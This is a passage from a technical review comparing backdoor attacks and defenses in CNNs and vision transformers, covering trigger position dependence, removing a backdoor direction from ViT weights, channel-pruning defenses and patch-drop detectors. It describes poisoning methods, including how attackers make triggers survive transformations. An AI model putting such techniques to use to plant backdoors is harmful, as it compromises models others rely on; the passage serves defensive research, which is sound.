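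Whether a CNN's decision depends on position is largely up to the layers after the convolutions. Let A_k(p) be the activation of channel k at position p. A dense layer on a flattened map has a separate weight for every channel at every position, whereas a global average shares one weight per channel among all P positions:

Flattened: Σₖ Σₚ w_{k,p} A_k(p)

Averaged: Σₖ wₖ (1/P) Σₚ A_k(p)

Suppose a trigger at position p raises one channel by a. In the flattened network, this adds w_{k,p} · a to the sum. If the trigger moves to q, it adds w_{k,q} · a instead, and no poisoned image trained the network to make that weight large. In the averaged network, the trigger adds wₖ · a / P wherever it is. Dense layers in small CNNs normally follow a flattened map, so those in Liu and colleagues' small CNN could tie the backdoor to one position even if the filters detect the trigger everywhere.

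Biscione and Bowers tested how well CNNs recognize ordinary objects away from their trained position. They trained the networks on small objects at the left edge of a black canvas, then tested them on the same objects across the whole canvas. Without pretraining, AlexNet and VGG16 did no better than chance. VGG16 reached 98% accuracy when global average pooling followed its convolutional layers.

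But a ResNet-50 without pretraining did poorly away from the trained location despite its average pooling. Its errors formed a checkerboard pattern, which is usually attributed to strides. Only DenseNet-121 did well on most datasets without pretraining.

Biscione and Bowers found that pretraining on ImageNet improved every network they tested. They think this is because random cropping during pretraining shows the network the same objects in many positions. Liu and colleagues used a pretrained ViT but describe no pretraining for the small CNN, so their main comparison gave the transformer an advantage that is known to help CNNs too.

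Transformers have no general advantage in handling shifts. *Reviving Shift Equivariance in Vision Transformers* (2023) reports that splitting the image into patches breaks a ViT's equivariance because it works like a convolution with a large stride, and that position encodings break it too. Rojas-Gomez, Lim and colleagues (2023), in *Making Vision Transformers Truly Shift-Equivariant*, also note that small shifts of the image change a ViT's output.

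### Larger CNNs

In a supplementary test, Liu and colleagues moved the trigger on a pretrained ResNet-18 with ImageNet images. This test avoids several of the main comparison's problems, since the dataset and resolution match the ViT's and a ResNet averages its final feature map. The average ASR was still only 5.0% for a 3×3 trigger and 7.5% for a 9×9 one. ASR fell sharply within a few pixels of the trained position.

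This makes dense layers an incomplete explanation, but the test has a serious weakness because the ResNet was trained with the trigger only in the top-left corner, which was also a bad training position for the ViT. If the ViT's faint corner trigger worked perfectly in its row and column and nowhere else, it would succeed in 27 of 196 cells, an average success rate of 14%. That is much closer to the ResNet's 5% to 8% than to the 80% or 99% from central training. A corner may be an especially bad position for a CNN too, because convolutional layers usually pad the image with zeros, and a filter can learn to respond to the trigger together with the border. Biscione and Bowers describe earlier work in which a different kind of padding kept CNNs from using such cues to absolute position.

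The step size also favored the ViT. Its trigger moved 16 pixels at a time and always landed exactly on a cell, whereas the CNNs' triggers moved one pixel at a time. In a ResNet-18 with a total stride of 32, only one in 1,024 two-dimensional shifts (32 × 32) keeps the trigger aligned with every layer. In a ViT with 16-pixel cells, one in 256 shifts keeps the trigger aligned, but the test used only those shifts for the ViT.

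Other studies have found that CNN backdoors depend on the trigger's position if it never moved during training. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, put a 3×3 square in the bottom-right corner of CIFAR-10 images and trained a VGG-19 and a ResNet-34. Moving the square by 2 or 3 pixels at test time cut ASR from 100% to below 50%. They randomly cropped the training images before adding the trigger, so its position stayed the same. *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors, without the Training Set* (2019) reports a similar result for a butterfly pattern fixed in the bottom-left corner, which worked reliably only there.

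Li and colleagues then showed that the attacker can remove this dependence without changing the architecture. They randomly flipped the poisoned images, shrank them by up to 4 pixels and padded them at random before training. These are the attack success rates, in percent, when a defender transforms the test images:

| Network and training | No change | Flipped | Shrunk by 2 pixels | Shrunk by 4 pixels |
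|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19, fixed trigger | 100 | 1.1 | 22.7 | 1.6 |
| VGG-19, transformed trigger | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| ResNet-34, fixed trigger | 100 | 0.8 | 14.9 | 1.5 |
| ResNet-34, transformed trigger | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

In this evaluation, the researchers also transformed the clean training images so that the black edges from padding could not become a second trigger. The CNNs could evidently learn a backdoor that still works when the trigger moves, but they learned one tied to a fixed position when the training data didn't require more. This difference may explain why the sticker backdoor in *BadNets* worked on real street signs, since the sticker's position in the image varied with the sign's.

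In a 2023 study of trigger characteristics, Abad and colleagues found that the best position for a trigger varied with the dataset and the model, and that CNNs used the trigger's absolute location only in some cases.

### An ordinary trigger on the same transformer

The strongest evidence against a general transformer effect comes from *PASTA* itself. When Liu and colleagues compared their attack with older ones, they measured the average ASR over all cells for a BadNets trigger that filled one cell of a ViT-Base. The last column removes the trained cell from the average:

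| Dataset | ASR at trained cell | Average over all 196 cells | Average over the other 195 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 99.9% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Ten ImageNet classes | 99.8% | 14.3% | 13.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.7% | 14.5% | 14.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 97.8% | 11.2% | 10.8% |

On ImageNet, the trained cell alone accounts for almost half of the average. On the two datasets with ten classes, most of the average could come from images that the model would have put in the target class anyway. Liu and colleagues tested the small CNN on CIFAR-10 too, and its 10% there is hardly different from the ViT's 14.5%.

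These results are hard to reconcile with the 99.3% for a centrally trained trigger. The difference can't be due to a weak BadNets trigger, because that trigger changed the ImageNet pictures by an average L2 norm of 39, about twice the 20 that Liu and colleagues give for the trigger that reached 99.3%. On the ten ImageNet classes, a trigger optimized to attract attention had almost the same norm as the BadNets one (42.0 and 42.2), yet it averaged 100% over all cells. Perturbation size, which Liu and colleagues credit for the wide reach of such optimized triggers, therefore doesn't explain the difference between these two.

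The trained position may be the reason. They don't state where the BadNets trigger was placed, and training it in a corner would be expected to give a low average. The pattern could matter too, if some patterns produce tokens that stand out more from those of ordinary pictures. Either way, a ViT can learn a patch trigger almost perfectly in one cell and fail to respond to it in nearly all the others. Triggers transfer between cells in some backdoored transformers, but this is not a general consequence of self-attention.

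### What a fair test would hold fixed

A better comparison would start with pairs of networks like those of Gu, Tresp and Qin, which have similar sizes and accuracy and the same training recipe. Researchers would fine-tune both networks in each pair on the same poisoned ImageNet pictures, with the same trigger pattern, size, strength and poisoning rate. They would also apply random crops and the trigger in the same order for both networks. They would need to train with the trigger in several positions, including the center and a corner, and repeat each run.

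The test should move the trigger by the same distances for both networks: 1 pixel, 8 pixels (half a cell), 16 (one cell) and 32 (the ResNet's full stride). ASR should be reported separately for each distance, because an average would depend on which distances the researcher chose. The calculation should exclude the trained position and images from the target class, and subtract the rate at which a clean model outputs that class. If the ViT's backdoor still worked after 16-pixel moves but failed after 8-pixel moves, the grid would be the cause. If it worked after both and the ResNet's worked after neither, that would be good evidence for the broader claim about attention.

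## Editing activations and weights inside backdoored models

Karayalçin and colleagues edited activations and weights inside vision transformers to find where the backdoor sits in the network, which moving the trigger around the image can't show. In most of their models, removing a single direction from the residual stream disabled the backdoor. Many defenses for CNNs search for a few channels that carry the backdoor, and this mismatch could explain why they do worse on transformers, though the evidence for that explanation is weaker than the evidence that the backdoor depends on a single direction.

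### The backdoor direction

The models were ViT-B/16 networks from BackdoorBench's public collection, trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or TinyImageNet with 1%, 5% or 10% of the images poisoned. The attacks were BadNets, Blended, WaNet and four others. TrojanNN pastes on a patch computed to activate chosen neurons. SSBA hides a text string in each image as a faint trigger that varies from image to image. BPP reduces the number of colors in each image, and Input-aware uses a second network to draw a different visible trigger for each image.

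Karayalçin and colleagues ran each model on n clean images x and on the same images with the trigger, x′. The backdoor direction at a given layer is the average difference between the two sets of activations h:

r = (1/n) Σ (h(x′) − h(x))

Averaging cancels most of the variation between images and keeps the trigger's consistent effect. One version of r uses only the CLS token and has 768 entries, while the other concatenates all 197 tokens and has 151,296.

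If r really carries the backdoor, adding it to the activations of a clean image should produce the target class, and subtracting it from those of a triggered image should bring back the true class. They call the share of triggered images that the model classifies correctly the recovered accuracy. For each model, they chose the layer at which the combined effect of adding and subtracting r rose most sharply from the layer before. These are the averages, in percent, over the 33 models whose ASR was at least 90% to begin with:

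| Edit | ASR | Recovered accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.7 | 2.1 |
| Add or subtract r, CLS token only | 67.6 | 21.3 |
| Add or subtract r, all tokens | 93.7 | 53.8 |
| Remove r from the weights | 6.7 | 64.7 |

In the two middle rows, the ASR is the share of clean images that moved to the target class when r was added.

At least in the earliest layers, steering all tokens is almost the same as pasting the trigger into the image, which makes the 93.7% for all tokens less surprising. A ViT turns pixels into tokens with a matrix E. When a patch trigger t replaces the content x_j of cell j, whose average content is x̄_j, the token at that cell changes by E(t − x̄_j) on average. Adding this difference to the clean image's token gives E(t + x_j − x̄_j) plus the position code, which is the trigger's own token with some of the image's variation added.

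The CLS result is better evidence of a backdoor direction, because adding the same 768 numbers to one token made the model assign two thirds of clean images to the target class. Karayalçin and colleagues didn't tune the strength of the addition or steer several layers at once, so a higher rate may be possible.

### Removing the direction from the weights

The last row of the table comes from a permanent edit, which they adapted from a study of how language models refuse requests. With r scaled to length 1, they replaced each matrix W that writes to the residual stream by

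W_new = W − r rᵀ W

The edit applies to the initial embedding matrix and the output matrices of every attention step and token-wise network. Each column of such a matrix W is a vector that the layer can add to a token. The product rᵀW gives each column's component along the direction r, and the edit subtracts that component.

A residual stream with two coordinates is enough to see how this works. Let r = (0.6, 0.8), and let one column of W be w = (2, 1). Then

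rᵀw = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2

w_new = (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6)

The original column consisted of two units of the trigger direction and one unit of the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6), and the edit leaves only the perpendicular unit. After the same edit to every writing matrix, the trigger cannot add anything along r at any depth.

Average ASR fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. The one clear exception was Blended on CIFAR-100. Here are the CIFAR-100 results, in percent, at a poisoning rate of 5%. The last column is recall, which seems to refer to the target class, meaning the share of clean target-class images that the model still recognizes:

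| Attack | ASR before | ASR after | Recovered accuracy after | Clean accuracy after | Recall, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 78.7 | 0.0 | 80.7 | 81.8 | 91, 70 |
| TrojanNN | 99.7 | 0.0 | 55.7 | 81.6 | 90, 0 |
| Blended | 99.5 | 53.9 | 22.8 | 81.9 | 92, 81 |
| SSBA | 98.0 | 0.1 | 73.6 | 82.8 | 89, 74 |
| WaNet | 75.8 | 0.0 | 69.8 | 70.9 | 75, 14 |
| BPP | 98.2 | 0.0 | 64.0 | 71.7 | 73, 38 |

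The edit evidently removed some ability to recognize the target class along with the backdoor. The TrojanNN model no longer recognized any image of that class. A model that never outputs the target class has an ASR of zero even if the trigger still affects it, so a zero ASR alone is weak evidence that the backdoor is gone. Losing the class lowers clean accuracy by at most one percentage point, because it is only one of 100 classes.

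Recovered accuracy is a better guide here. With BadNets and WaNet, it came within about a point of clean accuracy, so the trigger had almost no remaining effect. With TrojanNN, it stayed 26 points below clean accuracy. Karayalçin and colleagues attribute such gaps at least partly to the trigger covering or distorting the image. Not every model lost the target class, either. On CIFAR-10, losing a class would lower accuracy by ten points, but average clean accuracy fell by only 1.5. The TrojanNN model for TinyImageNet at 10% poison kept a recall of 88%, down from 92%.

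It isn't clear why the edit failed against Blended on CIFAR-100. A picture spread over the whole image might need several directions instead of one, but the edit worked on CIFAR-10.

The method isn't a practical defense because computing r requires the trigger, which a defender would first have to reconstruct. All of the models were transformers, so the results don't show that CNN backdoors lack such a direction. Computing the same averages over a ResNet's channels would be an easy and useful control.

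### Two routes to the CLS token

The layer at which r starts to work in the CLS token depends on the type of trigger. For fixed-pattern triggers (BadNets, TrojanNN and Blended), it is a late layer. For WaNet, SSBA and BPP, it is several layers earlier, but adding r to all tokens in the first layers gives a lower success rate than the attack usually achieves.

Karayalçin and colleagues attribute this to what the network has to detect in each token. A slight warp or a reduced palette disturbs every cell in a similar way, so the network can test each token separately for the same kind of disturbance and pass the result on early. A fixed pattern requires different detectors in different places. In a Blended image, for example, each cell contains a different piece of the Hello Kitty picture, so no single feature matches them all.

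Blended's trigger is as widely distributed as WaNet's, yet it takes the late route, as the patch triggers do. Whether a trigger leaves the same trace in every cell therefore seems to matter more than its size. This explanation also fits the displacement results for ViT-Base, where an ordinary BadNets trigger rarely worked outside its trained cell, as would happen if the detector were tied to one position.

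The jump came at a fairly stable depth for a given attack. With SSBA, it came at layer 6 on CIFAR-10 and layer 5 on the other two datasets, and the curves had similar shapes at poisoning rates of 5% and 10%.

To see whether the pattern holds outside ViT-B/16, Karayalçin and colleagues fine-tuned DeiT-Small and Swin-Small on TinyImageNet at a 10% poisoning rate. Swin has no CLS token, so they used the average over all tokens instead. With BadNets, steering all tokens worked from the earliest layers, but steering the CLS token or the average worked only in the last few. With WaNet, steering all tokens worked only after the first few layers, and steering the CLS token or the average worked from the middle layers on. Swin restricts attention to small windows, so the two routes don't seem to depend on attention across the whole image.

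*Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025) reports a change at a similar depth in a larger model. It compares two CIFAR-10 classifiers built on CLIP's ViT-L/14, one trained on clean data and one on BadNets data. The TEXTSPAN algorithm describes in words what each attention head responds to. When the trigger appeared, these descriptions stayed much the same in the clean model but changed greatly in the backdoored one, mostly in deep layers, including single heads in layers 20, 22 and 23. This fits the late route for patches, but confirming that there are two routes would require a similar analysis of WaNet.

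Adversarial examples provide a separate check. Karayalçin and colleagues changed clean images by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels per pixel, following the gradient until the model made a mistake. They then measured the cosine similarity between the resulting change in the CLS token and r. A value of 1 means that the two point the same way, and 0 means that they are unrelated. These are the averages for the CIFAR-100 models with 10% poison:

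| Attack | Layer | Images pushed into the target class | Images pushed into other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 6 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| WaNet | 6 | 0.68 | −0.13 |
| BPP | 6 | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| BadNets | 11 | 0.29 | −0.02 |
| WaNet | 11 | 0.73 | −0.06 |
| BPP | 11 | 0.87 | 0.12 |

None of these images contained a trigger, but by layer 6 the activations of those that ended up in the target class had moved strongly along the WaNet or BPP direction. With BadNets, there was no such movement at layer 6 and only a little at layer 11, possibly because the model was about to output the target class. One reason for the difference is that a perturbation this small can imitate a faint warp but not a white square. The movement at layer 6 still supports the claim that WaNet and BPP have a usable direction in the CLS token by the middle of the network.

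### Finding early routes in the weights

If a trigger reaches the CLS token early, early layers should contain weights that push directly towards the target class. Karayalçin and colleagues built a detector on this idea that needs no images at all. Let c_i be the row of the final classifier that reads out class i, and W an early layer's output matrix. The entries of |c_iᵀW| then measure how strongly each unit of that layer can raise or lower the score of class i directly. The detector adds up all entries above a threshold t in the first few layers to get a score s_i for each class, then computes

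Z = (s_top − s_second) / max(σ, t)

where σ is the standard deviation of all scores except the highest. It flags the model if Z is greater than 3.

The detector easily caught WaNet and BPP, was often borderline on SSBA, and failed completely on patch triggers such as TrojanNN, as expected from the late route. It takes about a minute per model and can also identify the target class. It would complement attention-based defenses, which work best on patches.

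The detector's result depends on the threshold and on how many layers it includes. It flagged WaNet under many combinations of these settings but SSBA under fewer, and a defender who doesn't know the attack has to pick one combination in advance. An attacker who controls training could also keep these weights small.

### Channels and coordinates

CNN defenses that edit a network usually work on channels. In *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2025) describe the common approach as multiplying each channel by a number between 0 and 1, where 0 prunes it. The methods differ in how they choose the channels. Fine-Pruning removes those that stay inactive on clean images and then fine-tunes the network. Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) removes those most sensitive to small changes in their weights. Channel-Lipschitz pruning (CLP) uses the weights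 to bound how much each channel's output can change for a given change in its input, then prunes channels with unusually high bounds.

All of these methods assume that the backdoor is concentrated in a few channels. This assumption has some basis in CNNs, where each channel usually passes through its own nonlinear function, so a single channel can detect the trigger. The digit classifier in *BadNets* had such filters.

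A transformer's residual stream is different because layers write to it and read from it through matrices. One could rotate the 768-dimensional space, adjust the matrices to match, and get the same outputs, apart from the effect of coordinate-wise scaling in the normalization layers. The design therefore doesn't require a feature to line up with a single coordinate, as Karayalçin and colleagues also point out.

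In the two-coordinate example, pruning either coordinate leaves much of the backdoor in place and distorts the clean feature. The column w = (2, 1) contains two units of the trigger direction r = (0.6, 0.8) and one unit of clean signal along (0.8, −0.6). Setting the second coordinate to zero gives (2, 0), which contains 1.2 units of trigger and 1.6 units of clean signal. Setting the first to zero gives (0, 1), which contains 0.8 units of trigger and −0.6 units of clean signal. Removing r instead leaves no trigger and preserves the one unit of clean signal.

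The problem gets worse with 768 coordinates. If r is spread evenly across them, each entry has size 1/√768, or about 0.036, and pruning m coordinates removes only m/768 of the trigger's signal. Pruning 77 coordinates, a tenth of the total, leaves 90% of the signal. Halving the signal requires pruning 384, which would also halve every clean feature spread in the same way.

An even spread also hides the backdoor from methods that look for outliers. If the trigger moves a token by 10 units along r, each coordinate changes by only 0.36, which may be less than its usual variation across ordinary images. Real backdoor directions could be much less even, which one could check by looking at the entries of r.

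The argument applies only to the transformer's residual stream. The feedforward network in each layer applies a nonlinear function to each hidden unit, and a few of these units could still be dedicated to a trigger. Pruning them might work as it does in a CNN.

### A learned mask removes some ViT backdoors

Channel pruning isn't reliable on CNNs either. Dunnett and colleagues compared several methods on four CNNs, using eight attacks, three datasets and three poisoning rates. Their own method, Invertible Masking using Selection (IMS), learns which channels to prune, while FT-SAM and SAU fine-tune all the weights. The median ASRs after each defense, in percent, were:

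| Defense | Type | 2 clean images per class | 100 clean images per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-Pruning | Pruning | 29.5 | 12.4 |
| ANP | Pruning | 51.4 | 16.7 |
| AWN | Pruning | 79.0 | 66.5 |
| RNP | Pruning | 71.1 | 80.6 |
| IMS | Pruning | 5.6 | 4.2 |
| FT-SAM | Fine-tuning | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| SAU | Fine-tuning | 1.9 | 2.3 |

AWN and RNP left most backdoors working even on the architecture the two methods were designed for. A pruning method may therefore fail on a ViT for reasons other than how the ViT represents the backdoor.

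IMS can be used without knowing the trigger. It learns a pruning mask and an inverse mask that swaps which channels are kept and pruned, except for a shared set that both keep. It then searches for small changes to clean images that cause the same wrong answer in the full network and the inverse-masked one. Because the inverse mask removes parts that the clean task needs, these changes tend to exploit the backdoor. IMS then adjusts the mask until the pruned network classifies the altered images correctly, and repeats the process.

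Dunnett and colleagues also adapted IMS to ViT-B/16 by masking the embedding dimensions in each block, which should be hard to prune. On traffic signs at a 10% poisoning rate, this reduced the median ASR to between 2% and 7% for BadNets and to 0.1% or less for BPP, with a small loss of accuracy. Against Input-aware, the ASR remained at 67% to 73%.

Masking could have succeeded against BadNets and BPP even if the backdoor was spread over many coordinates. If a later layer reads the residual stream with weights u, the trigger's effect on that reading is proportional to the sum of u_k r_k over k. A mask with values m_k changes this to the sum of m_k u_k r_k and only has to bring it close to zero. Suppose three coordinates contribute 0.5, 0.4 and −0.3, which sum to 0.6. Pruning the first and reducing the second to 75% leaves 0.3 − 0.3 = 0, although two of the three coordinates still carry the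 trigger. A mask learned from examples can find such a balance, but a rule that ranks coordinates one at a time can't.

Dunnett and colleagues also dropped the penalty that normally keeps the number of pruned components small, since ViTs tolerate heavy pruning. The mask could therefore change many coordinates at once. The results are preliminary and cover only one dataset, but they show that coordinate pruning can work on a transformer.

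### CNN defenses on transformers

Karayalçin and colleagues cite BackdoorBench's online leaderboard for the claim that defenses do much worse on ViTs. Wu and colleagues ran 16 defenses against 12 attacks on ViT-B/16 and three CNNs, but they discuss the defenses' performance using a version of ResNet-18 as the example. On that network, most defenses easily removed BadNets, while Blended resisted many of them.

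Some of the difficulty comes from normalization layers. Wu and colleagues note that the pruning methods ANP, EP and BNP use information from batch normalization, which a standard ViT doesn't have. The same problem can affect convolutional networks. In *Supplementary Material of “BackdoorBench”* (2022), Wu, Chen and colleagues left out ANP for a VGG-19 because it had no batch normalization.

The settings matter at least as much. When Wu and colleagues varied one setting at a time on the ResNet, the pruning thresholds of ANP, CLP and EP very strongly affected both ASR and clean accuracy. In the 2022 version of the benchmark, which covered only CNNs, they used the settings that each defense's inventors recommended. Where there were none, they looked for settings that reproduced the published results and used those for every other dataset and architecture. If they did the same when they later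 added the ViT, the defenses ran on it with thresholds chosen for CNNs.

Fine-tuning defenses don't depend on channels, so they should carry over to ViTs more easily, but they only work if the weights change enough to disturb the backdoor. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet that had learned a clean-label attack. At a 5% poisoning rate, the model already classified 99% of the fine-tuning images correctly, so its neurons barely changed and the backdoor mostly survived. At 10%, it classified only 92% correctly, and fine-tuning changed the neurons far more. A pretrained ViT often fits clean images very well, so ordinary fine-tuning may leave its backdoor intact too. A higher learning rate might fix that.

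Attackers usually backdoor a transformer by fine-tuning a clean pretrained model, so it learns the backdoor after the ordinary task. Zhu and colleagues argue, however, that this separates the two from the start. Such a backdoor should be easier to remove, so any comparison with a CNN trained from scratch on poisoned data should favor the transformer.

Abad and colleagues ran 15 defenses with their default settings on ViT-B/16 and three CNNs. On MNIST, many defenses preserved the CNNs' clean accuracy but considerably reduced the ViT's. On CIFAR-100, the ViT was the hardest network for many defenses to protect. Trap and Replace tries to confine the backdoor to a part of the network that the defender then replaces. It lowered the average ASR to about 7% on DenseNet-121 but only to about 51% on the ViT, although the two networks had almost the same average ASR without a defense.

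Abad and colleagues see this as a sign of tuning for CNNs. But they describe Trap and Replace as unstable on networks other than DenseNet-121, so its settings may suit only that network rather than CNNs in general.

On ImageNet, the ViT no longer stood out. Neural Attention Distillation, a fine-tuning method that was among the best on CIFAR-100, reduced average clean accuracy to 0.1%, chance level for 1,000 classes. Only Metasift, which picks out a clean subset of the training data, protected all four networks. It kept ASR at or below about 1% with clean accuracy between 66% and 80%, and the ViT was the most usable of the four. On CIFAR-100, Metasift had left an average clean accuracy of only about 12%. For both methods, the dataset made a larger difference than the architecture, which would make sense if their default settings suit some datasets and not others.

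When Abad and colleagues repeated one BadNets experiment ten times on ResNet-18, the ASR fluctuated strongly for more than half of the defenses. A gap between architectures based on a single run of each could therefore easily reverse in a second run.

**Neural Cleanse** tries to reconstruct the trigger, which a defender would have to do to remove r from the weights. For each class, it searches for a pattern and the smallest mask that make the model assign images to that class when applied as in BadNets. If one class needs a much smaller mask than the others, the defender concludes that the model has a backdoor. The search needs only gradients with respect to the pixels, so it doesn't rely on channels.

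Abad and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse and two other detectors, Unicorn and BAN, on ten poisoned models in each setting. On average, the detectors did slightly better on ResNet-18 than on the other three networks, two of which were also CNNs. When BadNets succeeded, detectors could find it across the different models. Neural Cleanse is erratic on CNNs too. Wu and colleagues ran it with five random seeds and found its detection step very unstable. The attack success rate dropped sharply when it found the backdoor and stayed high when it didn't.

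*One Pixel is All I Need* (2024) reports a clearer failure on a ViT, where Neural Cleanse could neither detect the backdoor nor recover the trigger, with or without a penalty on mask size. But the paper tested only its own attack, WorstViT, so the result may reflect the attack more than the architecture.

In the same paper, Fine-Pruning reduced clean accuracy faster than it reduced the attack's success. The test pruned the patch embedding layer, which turns pixels into tokens. This was probably a poor choice, because Fine-Pruning removes units that are inactive on clean images, and the embedding layer's outputs are unlikely to be inactive. They are coordinates of the residual stream, and no nonlinear function switches them off. The hidden units later in the network are more like a CNN's channels and would have been a better target.

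### Architecture or tuning

The drop on ViTs probably has more to do with poorly adapted defenses than with any special resilience of ViT backdoors. Karayalçin and colleagues disabled nearly all of the backdoors they tested by removing one direction, so these backdoors aren't unusually hard to separate from the clean task once the trigger is known. IMS removed two of three backdoors without knowledge of the trigger. The benchmarks that show the drop used methods and settings from CNN research, and Abad and colleagues acknowledge that default settings probably made several defenses look worse than they are.

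Architecture still matters for what a defender should edit. A rule that scores channels one by one has no natural equivalent in a ViT's residual stream, and tuning would not change that. There is no comparable reason to expect fine-tuning or trigger reconstruction to fail on ViTs. A direct test would give each defense the same number of tuning runs on a ViT and on a CNN with the same pretraining, then compare the best results. If channel pruning still did worse on the ViT but FT-SAM and Neural Cleanse did equally well on both, the residual stream would be the likely cause of the remaining gap.

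## Dropping and shuffling patches to detect triggered images

Removing a backdoor direction from a ViT's weights requires knowing the trigger. A defender who doesn't know it can test each incoming image without changing the model, by altering the image many times and counting how often the predicted class changes. PatchDrop blackens randomly chosen patches, and PatchShuffle puts the patches in random order. Detectors built on these alterations have mostly worked better on ViTs than on CNNs. This seems to be mainly because a ViT's predictions on clean images stay the same when patches are missing, so the detector flags fewer clean images by mistake.

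### Clean images with missing cells

PatchDrop comes from a study of unpoisoned networks. In *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) set the pixels of random cells to zero in ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. With half of the cells black, DeiT-Small classified 70% of the images correctly and ResNet-50 only 0.1%, although the two networks are about the same size. With 90% of the cells black, the larger DeiT-Base still reached 37%.

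They also compared each network's final features for a picture with its features for the damaged version. The correlation was 0.90 for DeiT-Base and 0.32 for ResNet-50 with a quarter of the cells black, and 0.77 and 0.13 with half of them black. Attention maps showed that DeiT-Base's early layers attended to the whole picture and its deeper layers mostly to the remaining cells. Softmax allows this because a token can give a black cell almost no weight. A ResNet's final average gives every position equal weight, and its filters probably also respond to the sharp edges around each black square.

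Training may explain part of the gap, since Naseer and colleagues list their DeiTs as trained with data augmentation and ResNet-50 as trained without it. But Gu, Tresp and Qin compared DeiTs and ResNets that shared a training recipe, and the DeiTs still made fewer mistakes when natural corruptions affected one patch of the image, even if the patch covered four cells. The DeiTs made more mistakes than the ResNets when the patch was adversarial. A ViT can evidently ignore a damaged cell but not a cell that an attacker has designed to influence it, and a trigger is more like a designed cell than a damaged one.

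### What dropping and shuffling do to a backdoor

Doan and colleagues applied both alterations to the poisoned networks from their attack experiments. Under BadNets, the ViT's clean accuracy fell only slightly on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB when almost half of the picture was missing, while the CNNs' fell much more. The ViT lost more accuracy on TinyImageNet. The ViT's ASR dropped sharply when only a few cells were missing. The CNNs' backdoors were more resistant to dropping, and in several runs their ASR rose again as more cells disappeared.

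Doan and colleagues suggest that CNNs and their backdoors rely on smaller regions of the image. Another possible explanation for the late rise in ASR is that a network may assign almost black images to one default class, which in a poisoned network could be the target class.

The sharp fall in ASR on the ViT is hard to explain. Random dropping covers the trigger equally often in every architecture. If 10% of the cells turn black, a trigger inside one cell survives in 90% of the images, so the ASR should keep about 90% of its value. A larger fall means either that the trigger touches several cells or that black cells elsewhere also weaken the backdoor. For example, if the trigger touches four cells of an 8×8 grid and fails when it loses any of them, dropping 6 of the 64 cells breaks it 33% of the time, compared with 9% for a trigger inside one cell.

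For distributed triggers, the architectures differed consistently when cells were shuffled, but not when they were dropped. With ReFool, shuffling reduced the ViT's clean accuracy a lot and its ASR only a little, whatever the cell size. The gap between clean accuracy and ASR was smaller on the CNNs, especially VGG11. This makes sense because the reflection leaves some trace in every cell, and those traces survive shuffling, while an object's shape does not.

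However, the loss of clean accuracy depends on how the patches are shuffled. Naseer and colleagues found that DeiTs kept more accuracy than CNNs under shuffling, the opposite of what Doan and colleagues report for their ViT. The DeiTs did best when the shuffling grid matched their own 14×14 grid, which changes each token's position but not its content. Doan and colleagues note that the robustness in the earlier work appeared with larger cells.

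Blended might not behave like ReFool either. If a ViT detects each piece of the Hello Kitty picture separately, as Karayalçin and colleagues think, shuffling would move the pieces away from their detectors and might disrupt both the backdoor and the clean prediction. Doan and colleagues didn't test this.

### The detector

Doan and colleagues turned the two observations into a detector, often called patch processing. Let f be the model, and let Dₜ and Sₜ be the t-th random drop and the t-th random shuffle. For a picture x, the detector counts how many of T trials change the predicted class:

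F_d(x) = Σₜ 1[f(Dₜ(x)) ≠ f(x)]

F_s(x) = Σₜ 1[f(Sₜ(x)) ≠ f(x)]

It then works in three steps:

1. The defender computes both counts for a set of clean images, fewer than 1,000 in these experiments.
2. The defender sets a threshold k_d at the 90th percentile of the clean F_d values and a threshold k_s at the 10th percentile of the clean F_s values.
3. When a new picture arrives, the detector flags it if F_d is above k_d or F_s is below k_s.

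A high F_d points to a patch trigger, because the class changes whenever a black cell covers the trigger. A low F_s points to a distributed trigger, which keeps producing the target class however the cells are arranged. The defender doesn't need to know which kind of trigger the attacker used.

If the trigger fills one of an image's 64 cells and each trial drops 6 cells at random, a trial removes the trigger with probability 6/64, or 0.094. If the class changes only when the trigger is removed, the chance of seeing at least one change in T trials is 1 − (1 − 0.094)ᵀ, which is 0.63 for 10 trials and 0.99 for 50.

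One trial that removes the trigger is enough to flag an image only if k_d is 0. In 50 trials the trigger disappears 4.7 times on average. If the 90th percentile for clean images is 4 changed predictions, only 51% of triggered images will exceed it. The detector therefore depends heavily on how stable the model's predictions are on clean images, and the ViT's tolerance of missing cells helps here. If a CNN's predictions on clean images change in, say, 20% of trials, a trigger that disappears in 9% of them won't stand out.

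### Detection rates on poisoned networks

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of triggered images that a detector flags, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of clean images that it rightly leaves alone. For BadNets, Doan and colleagues measured these values, in percent, with TPR first and TNR second:

| Dataset | ViT | DeiT | VGG11 | ResNet-18 | BiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.1 / 99.5 | 91.9 / 96.2 | 88.1 / 62.9 | 88.8 / 89.3 | 90.0 / 87.7 |
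| GTSRB | 94.9 / 98.8 | 93.6 / 97.7 | 20.2 / 80.7 | 93.8 / 90.0 | 93.9 / 92.9 |
| TinyImageNet | 95.8 / 64.8 | 95.8 / 64.7 | 81.3 / 20.5 | 99.0 / 56.5 | 98.6 / 42.6 |

Apart from VGG11, the networks have similar TPRs, but the transformers have higher TNRs. On CIFAR-10, the detector wrongly flags 0.5% of clean images on the ViT and 11% to 37% on the CNNs. BiT has the same pretraining data as the ViT and nearly the same clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, so neither factor explains the difference.

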